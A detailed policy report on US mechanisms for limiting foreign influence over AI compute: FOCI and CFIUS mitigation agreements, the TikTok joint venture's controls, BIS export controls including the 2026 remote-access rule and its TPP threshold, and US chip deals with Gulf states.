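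DCSA illustrates a security control agreement with a Danish company that holds 25% of a contractor's votes and has the right to a seat on its board. The contractor must appoint at least one outside director, a US citizen living in the United States who has a security clearance and no earlier ties to the contractor or the Danish company. The Danish company's director can still argue about budgets and strategy, and the contractor can still work on information at any level of classification.

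A special security agreement applies when the foreign owner controls the company. DCSA's model board has three outside directors, one or two company officers with clearances, and one or two directors who represent the owner. So a parent that owns all the shares can still be outvoted on its subsidiary's board. Before the company can see top secret information and certain other categories, such as nuclear weapons data, officials may also have to find that its access is consistent with national security.

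A proxy agreement removes that limit and gives the company unrestricted access to the most secret contracts, but the foreign owner gives up much more control. Three cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and oversee the company without taking the owner's instructions. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its assets or shares as security, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The company must also have the finances and organisation to survive as an independent business. A voting trust is nearly identical, except that the trustees also hold legal title to the shares.

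### Supporting plans

Changing who votes on a company's board does not control who can open its files, so companies under any agreement stricter than a board resolution must also write detailed plans for controlling access, which the security agency has to approve. These requirements come from the eCFR and *Industrial Security*, an archived government guide.

- **Technology control plan.** It keeps employees and visitors who are not US citizens away from information they have no authorisation to see, through special badges, escorts and separate work areas.
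- **Electronic communications plan.** It includes a network diagram that marks what the company shares with its owner. It also covers firewalls, remote administration, email, telephone and video calls.
- **Visitation plan.** It controls meetings with the owner's staff. Under a special security agreement, the company's security committee decides how much notice a routine business visit needs. Under a proxy agreement no visit counts as routine.
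- **Affiliated operations plan.** It covers services that the company and its owner provide to each other.
- **Facilities location plan.** It deals with offices close to the owner's, because the two generally cannot share an address.

A permanent committee of the board, made up of the outside directors or proxy holders and the cleared officers, oversees these arrangements. The owner's directors cannot join. The committee investigates violations and reports every year on the company's compliance, including any accidental breaches. Officials meet with the committee at least once a year. The agreements expire after five years. Much of the evidence comes from the company, so the system works best when officials have time to check it.

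DCSA staff may soon have much less time for each company. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending FOCI disclosure to many unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5m. DCSA's yearly caseload would rise from about 2,000 to 41,000, according to an estimate in Mondaq (2026). The extension might still leave out most data centres, since the law firm King & Spalding says the proposal generally exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides otherwise. Ordinary rented computing time could well fall under that exemption.

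### Mitigation agreements

CFIUS can impose similar barriers at companies that do no classified work, if it has jurisdiction over the deal. If a foreign buyer wants a company that holds classified contracts, the CFIUS and FOCI reviews run in parallel.

CFIUS writes the terms for each deal, but it lists the kinds it used in 2025. Some limit what the investor can learn, by restricting transfers of technical information or communication between the investor and the company. Others control access, for instance by allowing only authorised people into certain facilities, separating computer networks, or requiring approval before foreign nationals visit. CFIUS also borrows proxy agreements, voting trusts and security committees from the FOCI ladder. An agreement can also require a company to get approval before it signs contracts that give third parties access to its systems or data. This term matters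 most for a data centre because it can cover the centre's customers.

Several people then check compliance. A security officer works inside the company, and the US government has to approve the appointment. An outside firm, called a third-party monitor, watches the company and reports to officials, and an independent auditor examines it at intervals. The company normally pays both, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so many agreements include rules on conflicts of interest. Officials from the Treasury and at least one other agency read the reports and visit sites, where they interview staff, inspect records and test the controls on doors and computer accounts.

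If a company breaks an agreement, CFIUS can fine it or, for a serious breach, reopen the deal. In late 2024 the Treasury raised the maximum fine to $5m per breach, or the value of the deal if that is greater.

### Fewer agreements and fewer visits

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 246 | 242 | 234 |
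| Site visits | 43 | 79 | 40 |

In 2025 CFIUS took protective measures on ten notices besides the 15 that it cleared, mostly for deals that the parties abandoned.

The White House would count the smaller number of agreements as an improvement. Its 2025 investment policy called for an end to complex, open-ended agreements and preferred "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted in the law firm A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. For example, a company that sells its sensitive division needs no monitor for the next 20 years. National Law Review finds the figures consistent with that goal. On this view, CFIUS is dropping agreements that cost companies a great deal and protect little.

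The timing suggests the policy was not the main cause of the decline. Agreements fell from 41 in 2022 to 16 in 2024, before the policy existed, and have changed little since. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* also concludes that the data do not establish a causal link. CFIUS has not been ending old agreements faster either. It ended 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

The other reading is that oversight has become lighter, and the best evidence is the drop in site visits. At the 2024 rate, officials would visit each agreement about once every three years, compared with almost six years at the 2025 rate. A six-week lapse in government funding during 2025 explains only part of the drop, because it would have prevented about nine visits at the 2024 pace. But Mondaq compares the 40 visits in 2025 with 43 in 2023, so oversight was about as light as it had been two years earlier, and 2024 looks like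 an unusually busy year.

Penalties are harder to interpret. CFIUS reported four fines in 2023 and none in 2025, although officials found breaches on some of their visits. The law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* cautions that the absence of reported fines does not mean there were none. Officials may also have persuaded companies to fix problems without fining them.

Judging between the two readings requires knowing what happened to deals that would have received conditions in 2022. CFIUS may have cleared them unconditionally, which would mean weaker protection, or investors may have changed the terms before filing, which might mean stronger protection. The public totals look the same in either case.

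### The TikTok joint venture

TikTok is an example of how these barriers work when a foreign company keeps a stake. A 2024 US law required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to cut its ties to the American business or lose access to US app stores. On 22 January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over responsibility for the data of more than 200 million American users and the algorithm that chooses their videos.

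The American cloud company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX each own 15% of the venture. Fortune (2026) identifies MGX as Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment firm. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and eight other investors hold the remaining 35%. A company memo reported by Fortune (2025) assigned 30.1% of the venture to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors. If that figure held, ByteDance and affiliates of its shareholders together own half of the venture. They need not vote together, but many of them profit when either ByteDance or the venture does well.

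Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* sets out who controls what:

| Asset or activity | Who controls it | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| US user data | The joint venture | Storage in Oracle's US cloud, with outside audits |
| Recommendation algorithm | The joint venture | Retraining on US data, inside Oracle's cloud |
| App source code | The joint venture | Continuous review with Oracle's help |
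| Content moderation | The joint venture | Final say on policy |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | US companies in TikTok's global business | None described |
| Links between the US and global apps | US companies in TikTok's global business | None described |

The last two rows are the weak points, because an advertising business usually depends on information about users and a shared global app needs a constant exchange of videos and accounts. The founding statement does not specify which data cross those links. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, also has one of the seven board seats.

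According to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*, the 2024 law forbids any operational relationship between the new owners and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm or data sharing. But Congress let the president decide whether a sale met the law, and President Trump, who had promoted the deal, decided that this one did. The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, asked whether China could still influence the algorithm.

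Much depends on Oracle, which stores the data, helps to review the code and owns part of the company it is checking. If a review found a serious problem, Oracle's investment could lose value. Oracle has the technical skill, but a regulator that wanted an independent monitor would normally choose a firm with no shares in the business.

Longer searches for manipulation in the source code also delay updates, as Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to the venture's chief executive. The delay matters most for security fixes, because users remain exposed until the fix arrives. An AI company that had outsiders inspect the software on its chips would face the same choice between thorough reviews and quick updates.

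The venture keeps a Chinese company at a distance, but it brings MGX, a fund owned by another foreign state, unusually close to its security controls. David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, is a director of the venture and sits on its security committee. In a defence contractor under a special security agreement, a foreign owner's representative on the board could not join the equivalent committee. The seat does not by itself let MGX read user data or change the algorithm, but a member of such a committee would normally see audit findings and learn where the defences are weak.

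ByteDance had offered many of the same safeguards before. Under a plan called Project Texas, it would have stored American data in the United States, with Oracle as a partner, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. The plan did not satisfy American politicians, and Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the key difference in the new arrangement. Selling most of the shares reduces ByteDance's power to choose managers and put pressure on staff. But the sale is not evidence that the code is safe, so the reviews still have to establish that separately.

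A separate law bans TikTok from government devices, along with any successor app from ByteDance or an entity it owns. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again because ByteDance's stake had shrunk. Masnick (2026), who regards the original security fears as a moral panic, objects that ByteDance still owns 19.9% and that users kept the same app. The venture has promised transparency reports and outside certification, which would be better evidence than its list of shareholders. Its security chief, Will Farrell, was due to testify before the House committee on 15 September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026).

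### What would carry over to an AI data centre

The barriers against foreign owners would transfer fairly well to AI infrastructure. SoftBank controls SB Energy, which is to run the buildings at the Ohio campus. Under a special security agreement, SoftBank could keep its shares and a voice in the business while independent American directors oversaw security. A proxy agreement would be harder, because a developer that still needs its parent's money might not count as an independent business.

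The technical plans would transfer too, with some changes. A technology control plan could decide who enters the halls that hold the chips. An electronic communications plan could stop a foreign parent from administering the cooling and power systems remotely. But the rule against sharing an address would not work, because a foreign-owned landlord and its tenant have to occupy the same site. The plan would instead have to separate the landlord's technicians from the tenant's machines, and treat maintenance crews as daily staff rather than visitors.

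Lenders and large customers can influence a contractor without owning shares in it, so the FOCI rules may require the contractor to change a loan agreement, settle a problem debt or reduce its income from foreign sources. A data centre that depended on one foreign tenant could face the same requirements, but only if it also handled classified work.

None of these barriers would stop an ordinary customer that rents computing time. It has no votes to surrender or director to exclude, and its contract is usually not an investment to which CFIUS could attach conditions. The FOCI rules protect information from people without permission to see it, but a data centre's customer has paid for permission to use the chips.

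Suppose a Gulf fund owns 20% of a data centre, and its agreement with CFIUS requires approval for every large customer. An American company owns the data centre next door and has no such agreement. A customer that officials reject at the first site could rent identical chips at the second. The fund could also rent chips there through a subsidiary. An affiliated operations plan would cover computing time the fund bought at the first site, but not what it rented at the second.

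## How do export controls check who uses advanced chips?

Unlike investment screening, export controls can reach customers that only rent computing time. For years they did this poorly, because BIS controlled chip sales but largely did not control rentals. A remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that for data centres outside the United States.

### Licences, end users and end uses

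BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover listed goods, software and technical information. The regulations also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including the AI chips that factories in Taiwan make for American companies. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, who will receive it (the end user) and how they will use it (the end use).

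The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A sale from one foreign country to another is a "reexport" and usually needs a licence if a direct export would. A change of user or use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer" and can need a licence even if the item never moves. Much of the November 2026 rule is based on this principle.

BIS reviews license applications for advanced chips under published policies, which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out. By default, it denies sales to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and approves sales to a second group that includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Since its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has reviewed applications to sell some less powerful chips to China case by case.

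Some controls apply to specific buyers wherever they are. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for goods that others can buy without one. A listed company can try to avoid this restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies have a combined stake of at least 50%, such as one where two listed shareholders own 30% and 25%. BIS (2025) then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

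BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a stricter ownership test for AI chips in October 2023. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

### What a supplier has to know

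Many end-use rules apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The term includes awareness of a high probability of that use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier that suspects the use therefore can't escape the rules by avoiding proof.

BIS publishes lists of "red flags", warning signs that a supplier has to resolve before it ships. Examples include a buyer refusing to explain what the goods are for, ordering equipment that doesn't fit its business, or giving a freight company's address as the final destination. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a rule that added eight more. In May 2025, BIS also warned about rented chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*,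 supplying a data centre that would train AI models for a company based in China became a red flag that the chips might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The knowledge standard makes the seller do much of the investigating, although the seller profits from the sale. The standard suits a single shipment to one buyer better than a data centre with thousands of changing customers.

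### Showing technology to a foreign employee

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to an employee who is a foreign national, BIS can treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Technology here means information, such as a chip's design files, that someone needs to develop, make or sometimes use a controlled item. Explaining it in conversation counts, and so does letting someone inspect equipment closely enough to learn it. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the employee's nationality. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

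The deemed-export rule protects knowledge of how chips work, so it matters more to a chip designer than to a data centre. A technician who replaces a faulty chip learns little about how to make one, and a customer who runs a program on it from abroad learns even less. But most of a chip's value to a customer comes from running it.

### Approving a site in advance

Under the validated end-user programme, BIS can vet a foreign company once and then let American exporters ship it certain goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a "thorough" review and might ask operators for details of their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

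This came close to a separate access check, because BIS examined the site's customers and security regardless of who financed it. But any advance approval loses its value as customers change, unless the operator keeps reporting.

In January 2025 BIS split the data-centre programme into "universal" and "national" authorisations. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS did this because one party may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, run the computer security or use the computing power. A universal authorisation would have let a company from the United States or a close ally build data centres anywhere except embargoed countries. The company would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could have put no more than 7% in any one other country.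 A company with 100,000 chips could have placed 25,000 outside that group, but only by spreading them over at least four countries. A national authorisation would have covered named locations up to a set size.

The split was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger plan that the outgoing Biden administration published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and caps on how many chips most other countries could receive. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

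The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the control on model weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the validated end-user programme for data centres. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made products that contain controlled chips. The data-centre programme did not last long enough to provide much evidence about how well such approvals work. A July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates keeps its basic idea by exempting transactions between preapproved companies from licensing.

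### Renting chips abroad

BIS long held that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It gave that opinion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So after October 2023 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best American chips anywhere, but it could apparently rent them in most countries.

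Advanced American AI chips began to flow to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers, out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips served Chinese customers remotely, some probably went on to China, and some met local demand. Import figures don't show how many went to each use.

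BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the response. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. There are more than 20 such countries, including Russia and Iran. (Readers of the rule will find "Super Intelligence" wherever they expect "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order.)

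BIS reviews these applications case by case, but officials presume that they will refuse a sale of the best chips to a Chinese company. On paper, the company therefore has a better chance of renting those chips in a third country than of buying them.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, adjusted for the precision of the numbers:

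TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts those two steps separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group.

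NVIDIA's H100 performs about 494.75 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So it takes 758 chips to pass the threshold. National Law Review puts NVIDIA's newer B300 at about 54,000 TPP. At that figure, 223 chips are enough.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
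| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

NVIDIA sells the B300 in racks of 72. Three racks total about 11.7 million TPP, so a restricted customer could pass the threshold with four, which would fit in a small room. The smallest EU gigafactory would exceed it by renting about 3% of its first-phase chips to Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer purchase 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, which covers access rather than purchases.

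A company willing to wait could still train a useful model below the threshold, though one well behind the best models of late 2026. At 40% of their top speed, 757 H100s would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year, about the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". A company that gives one Chinese customer 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Finland needs a licence if the two sites are linked, because the total is 12.7 million TPP. Large cloud companies probably link many of their sites.

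The threshold applies to the data centre or linked group, not to the customer's worldwide total. Under the rule as written, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator passing 12,000,000 TPP. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips need fast connections to each other, but it could easily run ten copies of a finished model.

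BIS has not clearly resolved whether operators must add together the TPP of restricted customers that share a site, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, ten unrelated Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would use 15.8 million TPP in total, and a cautious operator would count all of it.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a Spanish operator buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved and the operator is the same. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that there is no exception for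 data centres run by American companies. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

Foreign products, including servers assembled abroad, are normally exempt from US export controls if only a small share of their parts is American. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has removed that exemption where someone in the supply chain knows that the covered chips will go to a restricted use.

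### Looking through customers to their owners

To show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use, a supplier has to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks. Those checks should cover whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The supplier therefore depends on the quality of the data centre's checks.

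Suppliers have to ask about more owners than the licence requirement covers. Suppose an AI startup headquartered in Singapore has no Chinese parent but has a Chinese shareholder with a 30% stake. Under the main text of the rule, its rental needs no licence, but the supplier still has to learn about the shareholder. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be extending the term "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership, and Jones Day describes the licence requirement as covering customers that people in embargoed countries own or control. An operator would need BIS's guidance to know which reading to follow.

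The rule also covers what a data centre's customers do for their own customers. A licence may be necessary if a French AI company rents the chips to train, or help train, a model for a Chinese company. BIS also applies this to companies that provide AI models to Chinese companies, which on a broad reading could cover an ordinary subscription. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to rewrite their contracts to find out what their customers sell and to whom.

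### The 90-day deadline and the exception for recommendations

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define a significant volume, though lawyers assume it means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which is serious for a business that has to replace its chips every few years.

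BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network, because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A company such as ByteDance, which depends on recommendations, could benefit. A system does not qualify if it does anything besides rank, filter or suggest, such as generating text, images or code. The supplier has to report the customer, the computing power and the checks it made.

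The exception will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models. The rule is also inconsistent about the exception. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a passage in BIS's introduction that lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence. That would leave little of the exception for existing sites. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

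### Licences for five more countries

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. BIS reviews applications case by case, looking at the country's own export controls and its cooperation with the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the agency has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

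This part of the rule requires no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report of what it shipped and to whom. An American cloud company can keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, but it needs a licence if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese companies.

The exclusion depends on where the recipient is headquartered, regardless of its investors. As the rule is worded, a foreign-controlled American company would qualify. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, could use the exclusion to equip a site in Brazil, while a Brazilian company with only Brazilian owners would have to apply. The exclusion may still make sense for enforcement, because BIS can more easily inspect records and punish violations in the United States.

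### Customers, investors and American sites

According to Katten, the licence requirement depends on the end customer. These cases show how the rules would apply to a data centre in Norway, a close US ally.

| Situation | Does a supplier or operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese bank lends half the money, and all customers are European | No |
| A Chinese company owns 30% of the operator, and all customers are European | No, unless it is the operator's ultimate parent |
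| A Chinese company is the operator's ultimate parent | Yes, for any number of advanced chips |
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| The same subsidiary rents 500 of the site's 800 H100s | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, because it uses more than half |
| A French company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |

An investor therefore matters if it is the ultimate parent of the operator or of a customer, and may also matter if it pays for the chips. BIS reads the 2023 rule as covering chips that a restricted company has bought "directly or indirectly", which could include paying through a partner. A Gulf or Japanese fund would not trigger the data-centre rule however much it invested, because its country is not under an arms embargo.

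Katten advises banks that finance data centres to examine the data centres' customers and to treat a breach of export rules as a loan default. Banks have good reason to do this, since an operator that lost access to new chips might not be able to repay.

Export controls are most limited at foreign-funded sites in the United States. According to National Law Review, the new rule does not cover chips in an American data centre because they have not been exported. If OpenAI left the Ohio campus and a Chinese company rented the chips there, neither the 12,000,000 TPP threshold nor the 90-day deadline would apply. The same rental in Norway would need a licence.

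### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out a chip does not move it. BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale sees the new rule as a large exception to that advice.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, since a Chinese company already could not buy the chips. Its position is strongest for new shipments, because the licence covers physical goods that cross a border and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them.

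Export controls are harder to apply when an existing site changes customers. The act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, which supports BIS's authority if renting to a Chinese company counts as either. But an operator could argue that it is still the end user and is still using the chips to run a data centre, and BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 support that argument.

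The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis, because it applies to services that may involve neither a shipment nor a change. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. In practice, BIS may not need such a prohibition, because it could refuse to license more chips for an uncooperative operator.

BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal. The 2023 rule covered chips sent "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS now says that this always included chips in a third country if a restricted company was their main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". In 2025, BIS described training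 models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military uses but did not say that a large rental was itself a violation, which also counts against its claim.

Companies have limited means to fight the rule. BIS put it into force as an "interim final rule" and will take comments until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment beforehand. The act also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary court review of agency rules, so courts may not be able to test its authority until it tries to punish someone. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it.

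Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the power, and a company challenging the rule would certainly cite that lobbying. The bill has some support in both parties, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. A similar bill enacted by the next Congress would give BIS clear authority over future rentals, but it would probably not decide whether the rentals of 2023 to 2026 were illegal.

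## What did the United States ask of Gulf states that wanted chips?

From October 2023, suppliers needed an American licence to send advanced chips to most of the Gulf, and Washington blocked large sales because it feared the chips would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The licence requirement also let Washington ask for something in return for approving sales. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar had energy, land and some of the world's richest state-owned investors, and in 2025 the Trump administration began to negotiate over chips and investment together.

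### Microsoft's stake in G42

In an earlier deal, American money went to the Gulf. G42 is a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to China worried American officials. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5bn in it, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances, which they described publicly only in general terms. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), says that G42 has cut its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei.

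The board seat and the cloud contract gave Microsoft some evidence about access, including which accounts used its machines. But Microsoft could not see work that G42 ran elsewhere, and it stood to lose money if it reported a serious problem.

### The May 2025 agreements

By May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf, Washington wanted investment to flow to the United States. The American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) and a White House statement covered by MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* set out the main terms:

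- G42 builds the campus, and American companies operate the data centres.
- Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers get the computing power.
- The two governments strengthen customer checks, and the UAE takes steps to prevent diversion.
- The UAE invests in, builds or finances data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to Arab Times. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote that Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. All the examples he gave were American companies (The National, 2025).

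These official statements don't include the number of chips the UAE could buy. The widely repeated figure of up to 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year came from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. It is plausible for a campus of this size. A current chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 500,000 would need about a gigawatt. Adding that many each year would fill the campus in five years.

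The investment pledges were far larger than the campus required. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists those deals alongside an earlier Emirati promise to invest $1.4tn. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600bn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Qatar agreed to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2tn, including direct investment.

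These sums are hard to take literally. The UAE's pledge equals about two and a half years of its economic output, and Qatar's figure equals more than five years of its own. The promise to match data centres is more concrete. At the prices NVIDIA expects in Ohio, computing systems for 5 gigawatts in the United States would cost $175bn to $235bn, or 13% to 17% of what the UAE has pledged.

### The first approvals for Gulf companies

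In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

For G42, that was 7% of the reported annual figure for the UAE. The chips would use about 70 megawatts, a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. Stargate UAE is the one-gigawatt cluster G42 is building on the Abu Dhabi campus with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank.

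Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". But BIS was still discussing those requirements with them when the department announced the approvals, and the announcement gave no details. The G42 approval also went further than what Lutnick described in May, because it let an Emirati company buy the chips itself.

### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026 Reuters saw a draft rule that would have extended similar bargains to most of the world, including close allies. The conditions would have depended on the size of the order, according to the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

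| Size of installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

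The "or" in the last row could have let the largest buyers pay instead of giving guarantees. It is unclear from Reuters' account whether buyers of that size would also have had to meet the conditions for smaller orders.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, thought the rule could help stop chips being diverted to China, but objected that its worldwide reach suggested officials cared more about leverage over allies than about security. The Commerce Department confirmed it was debating new rules and said it might formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States.

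By early December 2026 BIS had not adopted these tiers. Its November rule on remote access replaced the worldwide licence requirement with narrower controls, according to Holland & Knight. A buyer in France with no restricted customers therefore faces none of the draft's conditions. BIS and the Commerce Department have instead agreed on terms with individual Gulf states.

### A special status for the UAE

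The UAE got the most generous terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it onto the list of countries that qualify for the widest exemptions from American export licensing. Advanced chips still need a licence unless the buyer and all the end users are on an approved list.

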